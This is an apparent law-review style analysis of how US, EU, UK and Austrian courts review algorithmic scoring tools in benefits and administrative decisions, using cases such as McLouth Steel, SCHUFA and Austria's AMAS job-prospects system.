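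In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit said that whether an action is final and whether it is a legislative rule are separate questions. Under a 1995 policy, a plant that EPA had once classified as a "major" source of toxic air pollution stayed under the strictest standards even if it later cut its emissions. EPA abandoned that policy in a 2018 memo, and environmental groups and California sued. Finality depends on the action's consequences under the statutes and regulations that govern it. The Congressional Research Service describes the focus on "concrete consequences" as what distinguishes the finality inquiry.

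The groups still lost because the memo was not final. EPA had finished interpreting the law, but neither EPA nor a plant could rely on the memo as authority in a later proceeding, and a plant that wanted the lighter standards still had to go through the permit process. The ruling therefore removes an obstacle for claimants but does not make it easy to show consequences. Keller could get the 0.70 cut-off reviewed without proving that it is a legislative rule, which is a separate dispute with different remedies, but she would have to identify something in the benefits statute or regulations that gives the cut-off legal effect.

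EPA recommended levels below which states issuing permits could treat a new source's contribution to ozone or fine particles as insignificant. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2020), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to the recommendation because it was not a final action. States could choose whether to use the levels and had to justify each permit on its own record. A risk threshold that a federal office only suggests to other agencies would probably not be final either.

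Both approaches remain in use. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing *National Mining*'s result together with cases that look to an action's "practical effect." One of those cases, a later ruling by the same court, treated an agency's findings as final because it was already clear what the agency would do next. Another court has said that an agency's interpretation of the law can have sufficient consequences without directly binding anyone, depending partly on how authoritative it is. A claimant's chances therefore depend partly on which court hears the case.

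### The case for a practical test

Hickman and Thomson want courts to lean toward practical effects, and they argue first from history. In *Frozen Food Express* (1956), a federal commission had only announced which farm products truckers could carry without a permit. The Supreme Court allowed a challenge because truckers who disagreed with the list risked criminal penalties. In *Abbott Laboratories* (1967), drug makers could challenge a labeling rule before anyone enforced it, because they otherwise had to pay for new labels or risk prosecution. The Court discussed neither case in *Bennett*'s paragraph on finality. Justice Ginsburg made the same point in *Hawkes* and concluded that *Bennett* had left the older approach intact.

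Their second argument is that reviewing regulations but not letters gives an agency an incentive to use letters, which can get the same obedience without public comment or judicial review. They give tax notices as an example. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service announced that it intended to write regulations against inversions, deals in which an American company moves its tax home abroad. Congress allows such regulations to apply retroactively from the date of the notice, so inversion deals stopped at once, and several companies paid large fees to get out of signed agreements. The Treasury issued no regulations until 2016.

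The main objection, raised by the majority in *Soundboard*, is that agencies will give less informal advice if companies can immediately challenge it in court. Small companies that can't afford specialist lawyers would lose the most. Hickman and Thomson reply that fewer pronouncements with major practical effects might not be a bad thing. Agencies make mistakes in letters as well as in regulations, and people should be able to get those mistakes corrected before they cause harm. They argue that tentative views would still be protected from review, because a pragmatic test would cover only positions that are settled and that people could reasonably understand as settled.

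The reply is persuasive for letters that thousands of companies will read and obey, but it doesn't answer the worry about routine advice, because an agency may not know which of its letters a court will later consider major. The fear that review would discourage agencies from giving advice also seems weaker for internal scores. Keller's agency doesn't produce the 0.81 to help her understand the law, and she may never learn of it, so reviewing the cut-off would not deprive her of advice. But her not knowing about the score also weakens part of the practical argument. Mining companies could show how they had reacted to EPA's recommendation, while Keller didn't react to the score and would have to rely on what officials did with it.

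A practical test could also bring courts more cases than they can handle. In a system that scores 200,000 claims a year, every score has some effect on how staff treat a file. Hickman and Thomson would still exclude actions that have no real consequences, but they don't offer a precise threshold. The formal rule is more persuasive for individual scores, since a claimant can usually challenge the eventual refusal. The practical test is stronger when someone challenges a cut-off that governs thousands of cases, because some of the people affected will never receive a refusal they could challenge.

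### Delay, stigma and the risk of inspection

Some of the most common harms from screening tools do not take away a legal right. *National Mining* involved one such harm, from a process that resembled software triage but did not use AI. Litigation had stalled 108 mining permit applications at the Army Corps, and EPA began running them through a database that compared each one with the Corps' environmental guidelines. When the comparison raised a concern, EPA notified the Corps, and the agencies discussed the application for 60 days or longer. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the merits rather than dismissing the challenge for lack of finality. It held that the agencies could lawfully consult each other. It also held that they could adopt the process without public comment, because the process did not itself alter anyone's rights and the Corps still decided every permit.

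Delay mattered more in *Hawkes*, where the U.S. Supreme Court used the burden of the permit process to explain why the companies didn't have to apply for a permit before suing. The Court cited a study in which applicants for the most specialized permits spent an average of 788 days and $271,596. It did not treat the delay as the legal consequence that made the determination final.

Courts have generally not treated an accusation alone as final. In *National Mining*, the D.C. Circuit cited its earlier ruling that a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration was not final because it compelled neither the company nor the agency to act. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's complaint against an oil company was not final. The complaint began a proceeding that the company might win, and its only immediate effect was the burden of responding. A tool that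 selects a business for inspection will usually have even less effect. By contrast, an agency that ends someone's legal status takes away a right directly, so the Third Circuit allowed foreign students to challenge the termination of their student status in *Fang v. Director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2019).

| Consequence | How courts have treated it | Likely result for a tool's output |
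|---|---|---|
| Loss of status | Final in *Fang*, where the government had ended students' status | Strong claim if the output itself changes the status; weak if an official must still decide |
| Loss of a legal safe harbor | Final in *Hawkes*, even though the landowners could still apply for a permit | Strong claim if a rule or agreement protects people with a favorable score |
| Automatic denial | The APA counts a denial as agency action, and *Franklin* distinguished reports that leave the decision-maker a choice | Strong claim if no one can approve the case after the output |
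| Longer wait | In *National Mining*, extra screening was a procedural step that altered no rights | Weak claim; a suit over unreasonable delay may fit better |
| Reputational harm | Not enough for the warning letter cited in *National Mining* or the AT&T letter that Hickman and Thomson describe | Weak claim unless the label also has a legal effect, such as a bar on contracts |
| Greater chance of inspection | No close ruling among these cases; in *Standard Oil*, even a formal complaint was not final | Weak claim until the agency issues an order or imposes a penalty |

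## When a model or scoring formula is itself a binding rule

Ruth Keller could try to remove the 0.70 cut-off for everyone, not just overturn her own refusal, by arguing that the cut-off is a legislative rule the agency adopted without the required public comment. Courts have accepted this argument against several formulas, all much simpler than a modern machine-learning model. The closest precedent is a case about sludge from a steel mill.

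### The contamination model in *McLouth Steel*

Companies must follow strict federal requirements when they handle waste that EPA lists as hazardous. One listed waste was a sludge that McLouth Steel produced at its plant in Trenton, Michigan. A company can petition EPA to "delist" its own waste by showing that it lacks the hazards for which EPA listed that type of waste. McLouth petitioned in 1981. EPA denied the petition in 1986, relying on a mathematical model, and the company sued.

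The D.C. Circuit's *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988) describes the model, which EPA called VHS, for "vertical and horizontal spread." VHS estimated how far groundwater would dilute the toxic substances draining from a waste. It used the amount of waste and the measured concentration of each substance in the draining liquid to predict the concentration at a well, which EPA compared with a health standard. As an invented example, if the liquid contained 1.0 milligram of lead per liter and the model predicted tenfold dilution, the well water would contain 0.1 milligram per liter, and the waste would fail a standard of 0.05. EPA used "reasonable worst case" assumptions instead of conditions at the actual disposal site because those conditions might change. The model predicted significant lead and cadmium contamination from McLouth's sludge.

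EPA told the court that the model was a nonbinding policy and "one of many tools." In its published notices, EPA had written that waste failing the model might still count as nonhazardous, but also that the model "will be used" to predict contamination. Judge Williams gave more weight to what EPA did next. It told McLouth that waste "must also pass" the model. When another steelmaker, LTV, criticized the model's dilution estimates, EPA replied that it would not consider such comments because the model was already final.

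EPA had rejected the model's predictions in four of about 100 final decisions. In three of those, it was only correcting for faulty data fed into the model. In the fourth, it granted the petition on condition that the company test every batch of waste with the model. Williams concluded that EPA had never shown any willingness to question the model itself. An agency that follows the rule "if A, then B" is not questioning the rule when it declines to find B after learning that A is false. The model covered only six of the eleven factors EPA had to consider, but a formula that conclusively settles some of the questions before an agency is still a rule on those questions.

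Both points would help Keller. A caseworker who approves a claim after correcting a wage record has not departed from the cut-off. The agency could not defend the cut-off by pointing out that caseworkers use their own judgment on other eligibility questions, such as residence.

EPA also argued that it had asked for comments. It had described the model in a 1985 notice about six other companies' petitions, but it left the model out of the summary and put it under a heading about the "approach" to such petitions. The court found this too obscure to alert readers. McLouth did not have to show that better notice would have changed the result.

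The court sent McLouth's petition back to EPA without delisting the sludge or forbidding the agency to use the model. EPA could either put the model through notice and comment or treat it as a policy and remain open to "all challenges" to it in every case, starting with McLouth's.

### Parole scores, fines and a toxicity value

Three federal prisoners had won a similar case, *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (D.C. Cir. 1974). The Board's original guidelines listed nine categories of factors for officials to consider, with no formula. In November 1973, while the case was pending, the Board added a table. Officials placed the offense in one of six severity classes, then used fixed criteria to calculate a "salient factor score", which fell into one of four bands. The severity class and score band together gave a range of months to serve. Officials could still choose a date within the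 range or depart from it, though the court expected departures to be rare.

The court held that both versions needed notice and comment, because even the list steered officials toward some factors and away from others. A claimant today can't safely rely on the ruling about the list. Gersen (2007), in *Legislative Rules Revisited*, notes that until about the late 1970s many courts asked whether a rule had a substantial impact on people. *McLouth* and later cases focus on whether it constrains officials. The ruling on the table is the safer precedent, since calculating the score was "a purely mechanical operation."

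*Pickus* is also useful where individual decisions are hard to challenge. The Board argued that parole was within its discretion and that courts could not review it. The court answered that it was reviewing only how the Board had made its rules.

Twenty years later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to avoid this result with careful wording. It issued a schedule of fines without inviting comment, called it a policy statement, and repeated 12 times that the agency could depart from it. A false distress call, for example, carried a base fine of $20,000 for a broadcaster and $80,000 for a telephone company, with percentage adjustments for factors such as good faith. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), Judge Silberman found it hard to imagine why an agency would publish such a detailed schedule if it did not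 intend to limit its discretion.

The FCC had used the schedule in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in eight. The court accepted one at most:

- In three, the FCC had calculated the fines from the schedule and then dropped the cases.
- In one, it had applied a separate policy of not fining ships whose certificates expired at sea.
- In three, it had used the base fines but left out possible increases.
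- In the last, it had charged $1,000 instead of $8,000, and even that reduction might have come from the schedule's own adjustments.

The FCC's apparent departure rate of nearly 3 percent therefore fell to about 0.3 percent.

The FCC had also avoided defending the schedule at any stage. It said that the trade association's objections belonged in individual cases, but when someone facing a fine objected, FCC staff said that the argument belonged in a challenge to the policy statement. The court set the schedule aside, but the FCC's general counsel said that the agency would not refund fines already paid, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appeals court strikes down FCC guidelines fining broadcasters*. The *Pickus* ruling likewise left past parole decisions in place.

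A claimant can sometimes show that a document is binding from its wording alone, without a record of past cases. The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002) concerned guidance on cleaning up PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to use its own cleanup method had to assess the risks in one of two ways. It could calculate cancer and other risks separately, covering a list of harms that it "must" include, or it could use a single toxicity value of 4.0, which EPA would accept without further justification. The court held that this wording made the document a legislative rule, because companies could not propose a third way and EPA had committed itself to accepting the 4.0. It vacated the whole document.

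### Home-care hours in Arkansas

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* also involved software that decided how much help disabled people received, but it arose under state law. Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for aides who care for people at home. Nurses set the aides' hours until 2016, when the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups based on their answers to questions about their needs. The recipients' lawyer said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that the formula cut most recipients' care from about eight hours a day to about five.

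Seven recipients sued in January 2017. In November the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them, without requiring them to go through the agency's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. That ruling decided only that they were likely to win. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled for them and barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected.

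Unlike the agencies in the federal cases, Arkansas had gone through a rulemaking. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge found that the state's public notice did not refer to the specific nature and significance of the change in method. *Ledgerwood* is therefore better authority on how clearly an agency must describe an algorithm than on whether an algorithm is a rule. In that respect it resembles the part of *McLouth* about the obscure notice.

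Within a week of the recipients' victory, the state had approval for an emergency rule with the same formula. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed that finding, 5 to 2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted another rule, and the judge lifted the ban after finding that the department had followed the proper procedure, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

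### What makes a formula binding

Federal courts look at similar facts: mandatory wording, fixed weights or cut-offs, consistent use, and, most importantly, whether officials are really free to depart from the model or formula. Mandatory wording was enough to make a document binding in *General Electric*, but the FCC's 12 disclaimers did not outweigh its consistent practice in more than 300 cases.

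Fixed numerical criteria do not by themselves make a policy a binding rule. In *Clarian Health West, LLC v. Hargan* (2017), the D.C. Circuit considered a Medicare manual that told contractors to recalculate certain extra payments to a hospital if its ratio of costs to charges had shifted by at least 10 percentage points and the payments exceeded $500,000. An Indiana hospital met both criteria and had to repay $2.4 million. The court held that the manual only set enforcement priorities. The central Medicare office had to approve each recalculation, and contractors could ask to include hospitals that did not meet the criteria. A regulation adopted after public comment already allowed the government to recalculate payments, so the manual only helped it choose which hospitals to check.

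By analogy, an agency may not need to seek public comment on a score that selects claims for a full examination. However, in 1999 the same court required public comment on an OSHA inspection plan that pressed employers to adopt safety measures beyond what the law required. A score that determines eligibility is closer to the model in *McLouth*.

Keller's agency only suggests a refusal above 0.70, so its wording is weaker evidence of a binding rule than EPA's "must." Her lawyer would look for proof that caseworkers cannot reject the reasoning behind the score. Suppose a caseworker believes that the model overestimates the earnings of seasonal workers. If she may approve the claim for that reason, the agency has a good argument that the cut-off is a policy. If she may only correct the wage records, *McLouth* favors Keller. Whether the model learned its weights from data or staff chose them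 should make no difference, because the same inputs produce the same score until the next update, as they did in the parole system.

### Exemptions from public comment

Keller's most serious obstacle may be the type of program, because the APA exempts matters relating to "loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from notice and comment. In the D.C. Circuit's *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980), Maryland challenged a new method of estimating unemployment that the state said significantly cut its share of federal job money. The court noted that such a method would ordinarily be exempt. Maryland could proceed only because the Department of Labor had waived the exemption in its own regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar waiver in 1971 and withdrew it in 2025.

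Some benefit statutes impose their own rulemaking requirements. The Medicare Act, for example, requires a regulation for any policy that "establishes or changes a substantive legal standard" on payment for services. If Keller's agency has no waiver and no such statute applies, she cannot defeat the cut-off for lack of public comment. She could still argue that the cut-off is arbitrary or conflicts with the benefits law.

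Agencies can also issue interpretive rules, which explain what existing law means, without taking public comment. In *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996), which Gersen discusses, a regulation required a dealer in lions and tigers to keep them in enclosures strong enough to contain them. An internal memo interpreted this to mean a perimeter fence at least eight feet high, and the dealer's was six feet. The Seventh Circuit held that the memo required public comment because no one could work out from the regulation why a fence had to be eight feet high instead of seven and a half or nine. Keller could make the same argument about the 0.70 figure.

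The procedural exemption covers software that affects only how an agency handles cases. In *Batterton*, the D.C. Circuit described procedural rules as those that do not themselves alter people's rights or interests, although they may change how people present themselves to an agency. A tool that puts easy disability claims at the front of the queue probably qualifies, but a score cut-off for refusing claims probably does not, because the *Pickus* court excluded criteria for deciding whether a claim has merit.

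### When the agency retrains the model

Most of these formulas stayed the same from case to case, but an agency might retrain a machine-learning model every month. The APA defines rulemaking to include amending a rule, and the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must amend a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. A strict reading of that holding could require a new round of comments whenever a model's weights change.

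*Batterton* suggests a more workable distinction. The Department of Labor regularly produced new unemployment figures, but it was the method for calculating them that needed public comment. Scoring a new claim or correcting someone's wages is like producing a new figure. Retraining the model is harder to classify. Suppose it raises Keller's score from 0.66 to 0.81 on identical records, putting her above an unchanged cut-off. If 3 percent of 200,000 claims cross the cut-off in this way, the update changes the suggested result for 6,000 claims. Maryland faced a similar change when the department altered how it calculated a crucial input to the statutory formula for distributing money, while the formula itself stayed the same.

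An agency could reduce this problem by seeking comment on the retraining process, including the data, the outcome the model predicts, the cut-off and the limits on error. New weights produced by that process would then look like an application of the rule, while a change to the cut-off or the predicted outcome would look like an amendment. None of these cases decides the point. A rule that let the agency change almost anything would also give the public little to comment on.

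Frequent updates should not make a model immune from review. In *General Electric*, EPA argued that its guidance was not final because the agency was still studying PCBs and would revise the document as needed. The D.C. Circuit replied that if probable revision defeated finality, rules that needed regular scientific updates might never be final.

An agency may also replace the model during a lawsuit and argue that the case is moot, meaning that nothing remains for the court to decide. This argument failed in *Pickus*, where the new parole table had the same procedural defect as the old list, and in *Batterton*, where the department could change its method again before a court had time to rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court, however, dismissed an appeal as moot after that state's department properly adopted a replacement rule.

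### Whole programs and time limits

The Supreme Court's rule against program-wide challenges comes from *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990). An environmental group sued over the government's "land withdrawal review program," the group's name for many separate decisions about opening public land to mining and other uses. The Court held that the program was not an agency action that anyone could challenge. In a footnote, however, it said that a plaintiff could challenge a specific order applying a particular measure across all those decisions, if the order was final and ripe. The 0.70 cut-off fits that description.

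*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits suits over an agency's failure to act. The plaintiffs wanted the government to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Court held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. Keller therefore could not obtain an order for the agency to "monitor the model properly," though she might obtain one for a particular accuracy test if a statute required it.

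Time limits became less of an obstacle after *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for suing runs from the plaintiff's injury. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The truck stop argued that the rule conflicted with a statute, but the Court's reasoning should also cover a claim that an agency skipped public comment. Some courts had previously counted the time for those claims from the rule's adoption, and agencies may defend that approach. *Corner Post* does not help where Congress has set a deadline that runs from the rule's adoption, such as the 60 days allowed by the toxic substances law in *General Electric*.

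### Consistency and delay

Agencies have a serious argument for formulas. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975), a report from the Parole Board's research unit, warned that unguided discretion can lead to arbitrary and unequal decisions. After the 2018 ruling in Arkansas, a federal official similarly wrote that the federal government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*), so the state could not go back to letting nurses set the hours.

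But this argument supports using a formula, not adopting one without public comment. It also undermines the claim that the formula is optional, since a formula produces consistent results only if officials generally follow it. The *Pickus* court required the Board to hear from the public before adopting the parole criteria, but did not call the criteria unfair or undesirable.

The complaint about delay is stronger. David Franklin's *Legislative Rules, Nonlegislative Rules, and the Perils of the Short Cut* explains that the APA presents rulemaking as a simple process, but Congress, presidents and courts have added impact studies, White House review and detailed explanations, and it can now take years. After losing in court in 1994, the FCC proposed new penalty guidelines in February 1995 and published the final version in August 1997, according to the Federal Register (1997), and a model could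 become obsolete during a delay that long.

Some scholars would let an agency skip public comment whenever it likes, if it then defends the policy from scratch each time someone challenges it. Gersen would drop much of the current doctrine. Franklin objects that later review by a judge is no substitute for public comment beforehand, and that people harmed by a policy may never get a chance to challenge it. The objection seems especially strong for benefits software, because few people who lose a modest monthly payment can afford to sue, and fewer still could explain what is wrong with a model. The alternative in *McLouth* was to keep the model open to challenge in every case, which was realistic for an agency that had made about 100 decisions. An agency with 200,000 claims a year would have to let its caseworkers hear arguments against the model itself, and would lose much of the speed and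 uniformity it bought the software to get.

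## The tests used in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

A court in the United States would probably review Ruth Keller's score of 0.81 only as a step toward the decision to refuse her. In the European Union, the score could itself count as a decision, and possibly an unlawful one, even though a caseworker decided the outcome. The difference comes from data protection law, which determines whether people are entitled to certain safeguards when software evaluates them. Unlike the American finality test, it does not determine whether a court may hear a challenge to a government decision. Each European country settles that under its own administrative law.

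### The credit score that was already a decision

The main EU provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies as well as public bodies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their health, finances or performance at work. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually have to rely on the last exception.

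The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed a loophole in Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. Under a literal reading, an agency could avoid the article by having an official click "approve," because the decision would then no longer rest "solely" on software.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with groups of people who have similar characteristics. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and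 that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The Court of Justice of the European Union divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, such as SCHUFA's credit score. Software had produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. The third depended on how lenders used the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where it was too low. Producing a score was therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

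The judges treated the automated scoring, which involved no person, as the decision, so they did not need to examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered OQ's application. They used the bank's behavior as evidence of the score's effect on her. Under SCHUFA, such evidence can help establish that a score is a decision, whereas in *Bennett v. Spear*, evidence that agencies almost always followed the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinions helped the ranchers only with standing.

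The judges were concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it would not have made the decision. The lender would have made the decision but generally could not explain the score, because it lacked the information. This argument is strongest when one organization produces the score and another acts on it. The gap is narrower when an agency runs its own model, because the agency holds both the score and the claimant's file. However, a caseworker using a contractor's model may know as little about it as OQ's lender did.

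How strongly an official must rely on a score is still undefined. In the English text, the lender "draws strongly" on the score in the ruling itself, while in the reasoning the score plays a "determining role," which sounds like a stricter test. The German text, the authentic language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisive," in both places. Neither version sets a numerical threshold. "Almost all cases" described what German banks did, not a required minimum, so a tool that officials follow 80 percent of the time might or might not meet the test. The finding also concerned only people with inadequate scores. For Keller, the comparable figure would be how often caseworkers refuse claimants above 0.70, not how often they agree with the software across all 200,000 claims.

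A score that counts as a decision can still be lawful if a valid exception applies. The Wiesbaden court therefore still had to determine whether German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring. It had serious doubts, partly because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production. Without a valid exception, the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

### Austria's job-prospects tool

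The main test of this reasoning in government came from Austria. In 2016 the country's Public Employment Service began developing a regression-based statistical model called AMAS, short for the German for "labor market opportunities assistance system." Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said a developer today would probably use AI instead, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

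AMAS estimated how likely a job seeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed the system's ten inputs: age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labor market, and how long the person had been registered with the service. The estimate placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

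The group affected what help a person could get. People with high prospects would be steered quickly toward jobs, and those with medium prospects could use every service, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade news report. Those with low prospects kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures but not to expensive specialized training. Advisers were supposed to treat the result as a starting point, discuss it with the job seeker, choose the group themselves and record any disagreement. AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, which an adviser could learn about by talking to the person.

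The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for advisers from January 1, 2021. On August 16, 2020, Austria's Data Protection Authority prohibited AMAS from that date unless the service found a suitable legal basis first. The authority argued that the statute governing the service described its tasks too generally to authorize profiling, which creates new information about a person. It also relied on Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that no outside body could enforce them. It said an adviser might rely on the score alone in some cases.

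The service appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which ranks below the Supreme Administrative Court, and won in December 2020. The judges held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that shorter interviews could lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The judges replied that this would be a failure to follow the rules, but a separate matter from whether the system itself was lawful. Their approach resembled the formal view in *National Mining*, where the question was whether anyone could lawfully ignore EPA's guidance.

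The authority appealed in turn. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned the lower court's decision two weeks after it, on December 21, 2023. The advisers' final say was not enough to decide the case, because OQ's lender in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Separating the score from the later decision might be a pure formality. Training and guidelines could support a finding that advisers did not rely *solely* on AMAS, but the score might still have decided a person's group. The lower court had made no findings on what else advisers considered, how much weight they gave it, or how they were meant to use the score, so it had to hold a hearing to establish these facts.

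In this ruling the court also applied SCHUFA to a single organization. AMAS and the advisers both belonged to the employment service, so the gap between two companies that had concerned the Court of Justice did not exist in the same form. If an agency could avoid Article 22 by running the tool itself, the protection would depend on how the agency was organized.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the Data Protection Authority's other objection, holding that the statute described the service's tasks, and the data it could use for them, clearly enough for ordinary data processing. But the court found nothing in the statute to authorize AMAS under Article 22 if the score turned out to be a decision, and it left open whether another legal basis existed.

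Part of the court's reasoning shows how much this test differs from a test of finality. Job seekers had no legal right to a particular support plan or to the measures it proposed, and the plan could not directly cause a loss of benefits. The court therefore classified the advice as a service rather than an exercise of official power. An American judge would probably find that such a plan has no legal consequences and dismiss the case. But the score behind the plan could be a decision under Article 22, because missing out on training may significantly affect someone who never had a right to it.

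### What decided the case in 2025

On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again, this time after examining how advisers were supposed to work. According to PPC Land's report of the judgment, an adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing the person's prospects. Advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases, and they were trained to look for what the model missed. For example, the model reduced education to three levels, so the adviser had to assess any more detailed qualifications.

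The system also gave advisers practical ways to disagree. They could open an explanation of the classification and, if they doubted it, ask an "AMAS representative" in their regional office to check it. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction to a score. The service monitored changes so that it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the results, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

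The Data Protection Authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion. The judges answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions and the controls on them.

That answer is less solid than the list of safeguards suggests. Most of the evidence concerned how the service had designed the process, not what advisers did with the scores. There was little practice to examine, since AMAS never got past a pilot that began in late 2018, and the service had to delete its AMAS data in the fall of 2020, as The International reports. The monitoring would have been the most useful safeguard in a larger system because it could reveal an office where nobody ever changed a score, but it would help job seekers only if managers acted on what they saw.

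Still, the ruling gives agencies a realistic way to stay outside Article 22. Besides the power to depart from the score, the official needs other information, time with the person, a way to question the model and some assurance that disagreement is welcome. Keller's caseworker had the power to approve her claim, but her file shows none of these other supports.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Kopf said the service would not revive AMAS, although the ruling allowed its use. He estimated that the forced deletion had destroyed nearly all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million.

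### A possible influence is not enough

A later Austrian case, which concerned a credit agency rather than AMAS, limited what an individual can claim. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. Two years later he asked the credit agency for his data, including an account of any automated decision. The Federal Administrative Court sided with him, reasoning that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or installments. The agency complained that this reasoning required only that a score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to a decision.

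On June 11, 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency. The lower court had not established that the company made a particular decision about this man, or how such a decision affected him. A general finding that scores are a decisive factor for the agency's customers was not enough. The case concerned only the right to information about a score, but it relied on the same reading of Article 22 as the AMAS ruling.

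The requirement partly resembles finality, since in both systems a person usually has to point to something that happened to them. Keller could point to the refusal she received, but a mere suspicion that a score circulated among agencies would not be enough. A regulator can act sooner, as the Data Protection Authority did against AMAS. It acted on its own initiative, months before the planned national launch, without waiting for a job seeker to lose a training place. American plaintiffs find it hard to bring a similarly early challenge to a cut-off.

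### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on February 5, 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

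The consequences are milder than in the EU. Article 22B still restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, but most others are now allowed with safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards that Article 22C requires: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

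"Meaningful" must exclude a token signature, or the word would add nothing. But the Act does not specify what an official must read or how long they must spend on a file. An official could have full authority to reject a recommendation and never use it. Keller's lawyer would argue that her caseworker's click was not meaningful because the entire case against her rested on the score. The agency would answer that the caseworker could have opened the wage records at any time. The instruction to consider profiling favors Keller because it focuses the inquiry on what produced the decision.

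She could also cite SCHUFA, but it does not bind UK courts because the judgment came after the UK's transition out of the EU ended in 2020. The wording of Article 22A also makes the argument harder, because it refers to human involvement in taking the decision. That suggests looking at the official's work, whereas SCHUFA treated the score as itself a decision.

### The duty to inquire

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply if human involvement is meaningful, even where AI materially influenced the result. The claimant must then rely on ordinary public law. English courts can review a decision, an action or a failure to act in the exercise of a public function, so claimants do not face a statutory finality test like section 704. In most cases they will challenge the refusal and argue about how the official reached it.

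Huq supports that argument with a 1970s dispute over schools, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to choose pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to follow the approved plan. Lord Diplock's test was whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

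Similarly, an official who relies on a score may know what the software recommends but not whether it does the task well. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty should therefore cover the tool's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the individual case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output. In Keller's case, the agency might have to show that it knew how often its database attached wage records to the wrong person.

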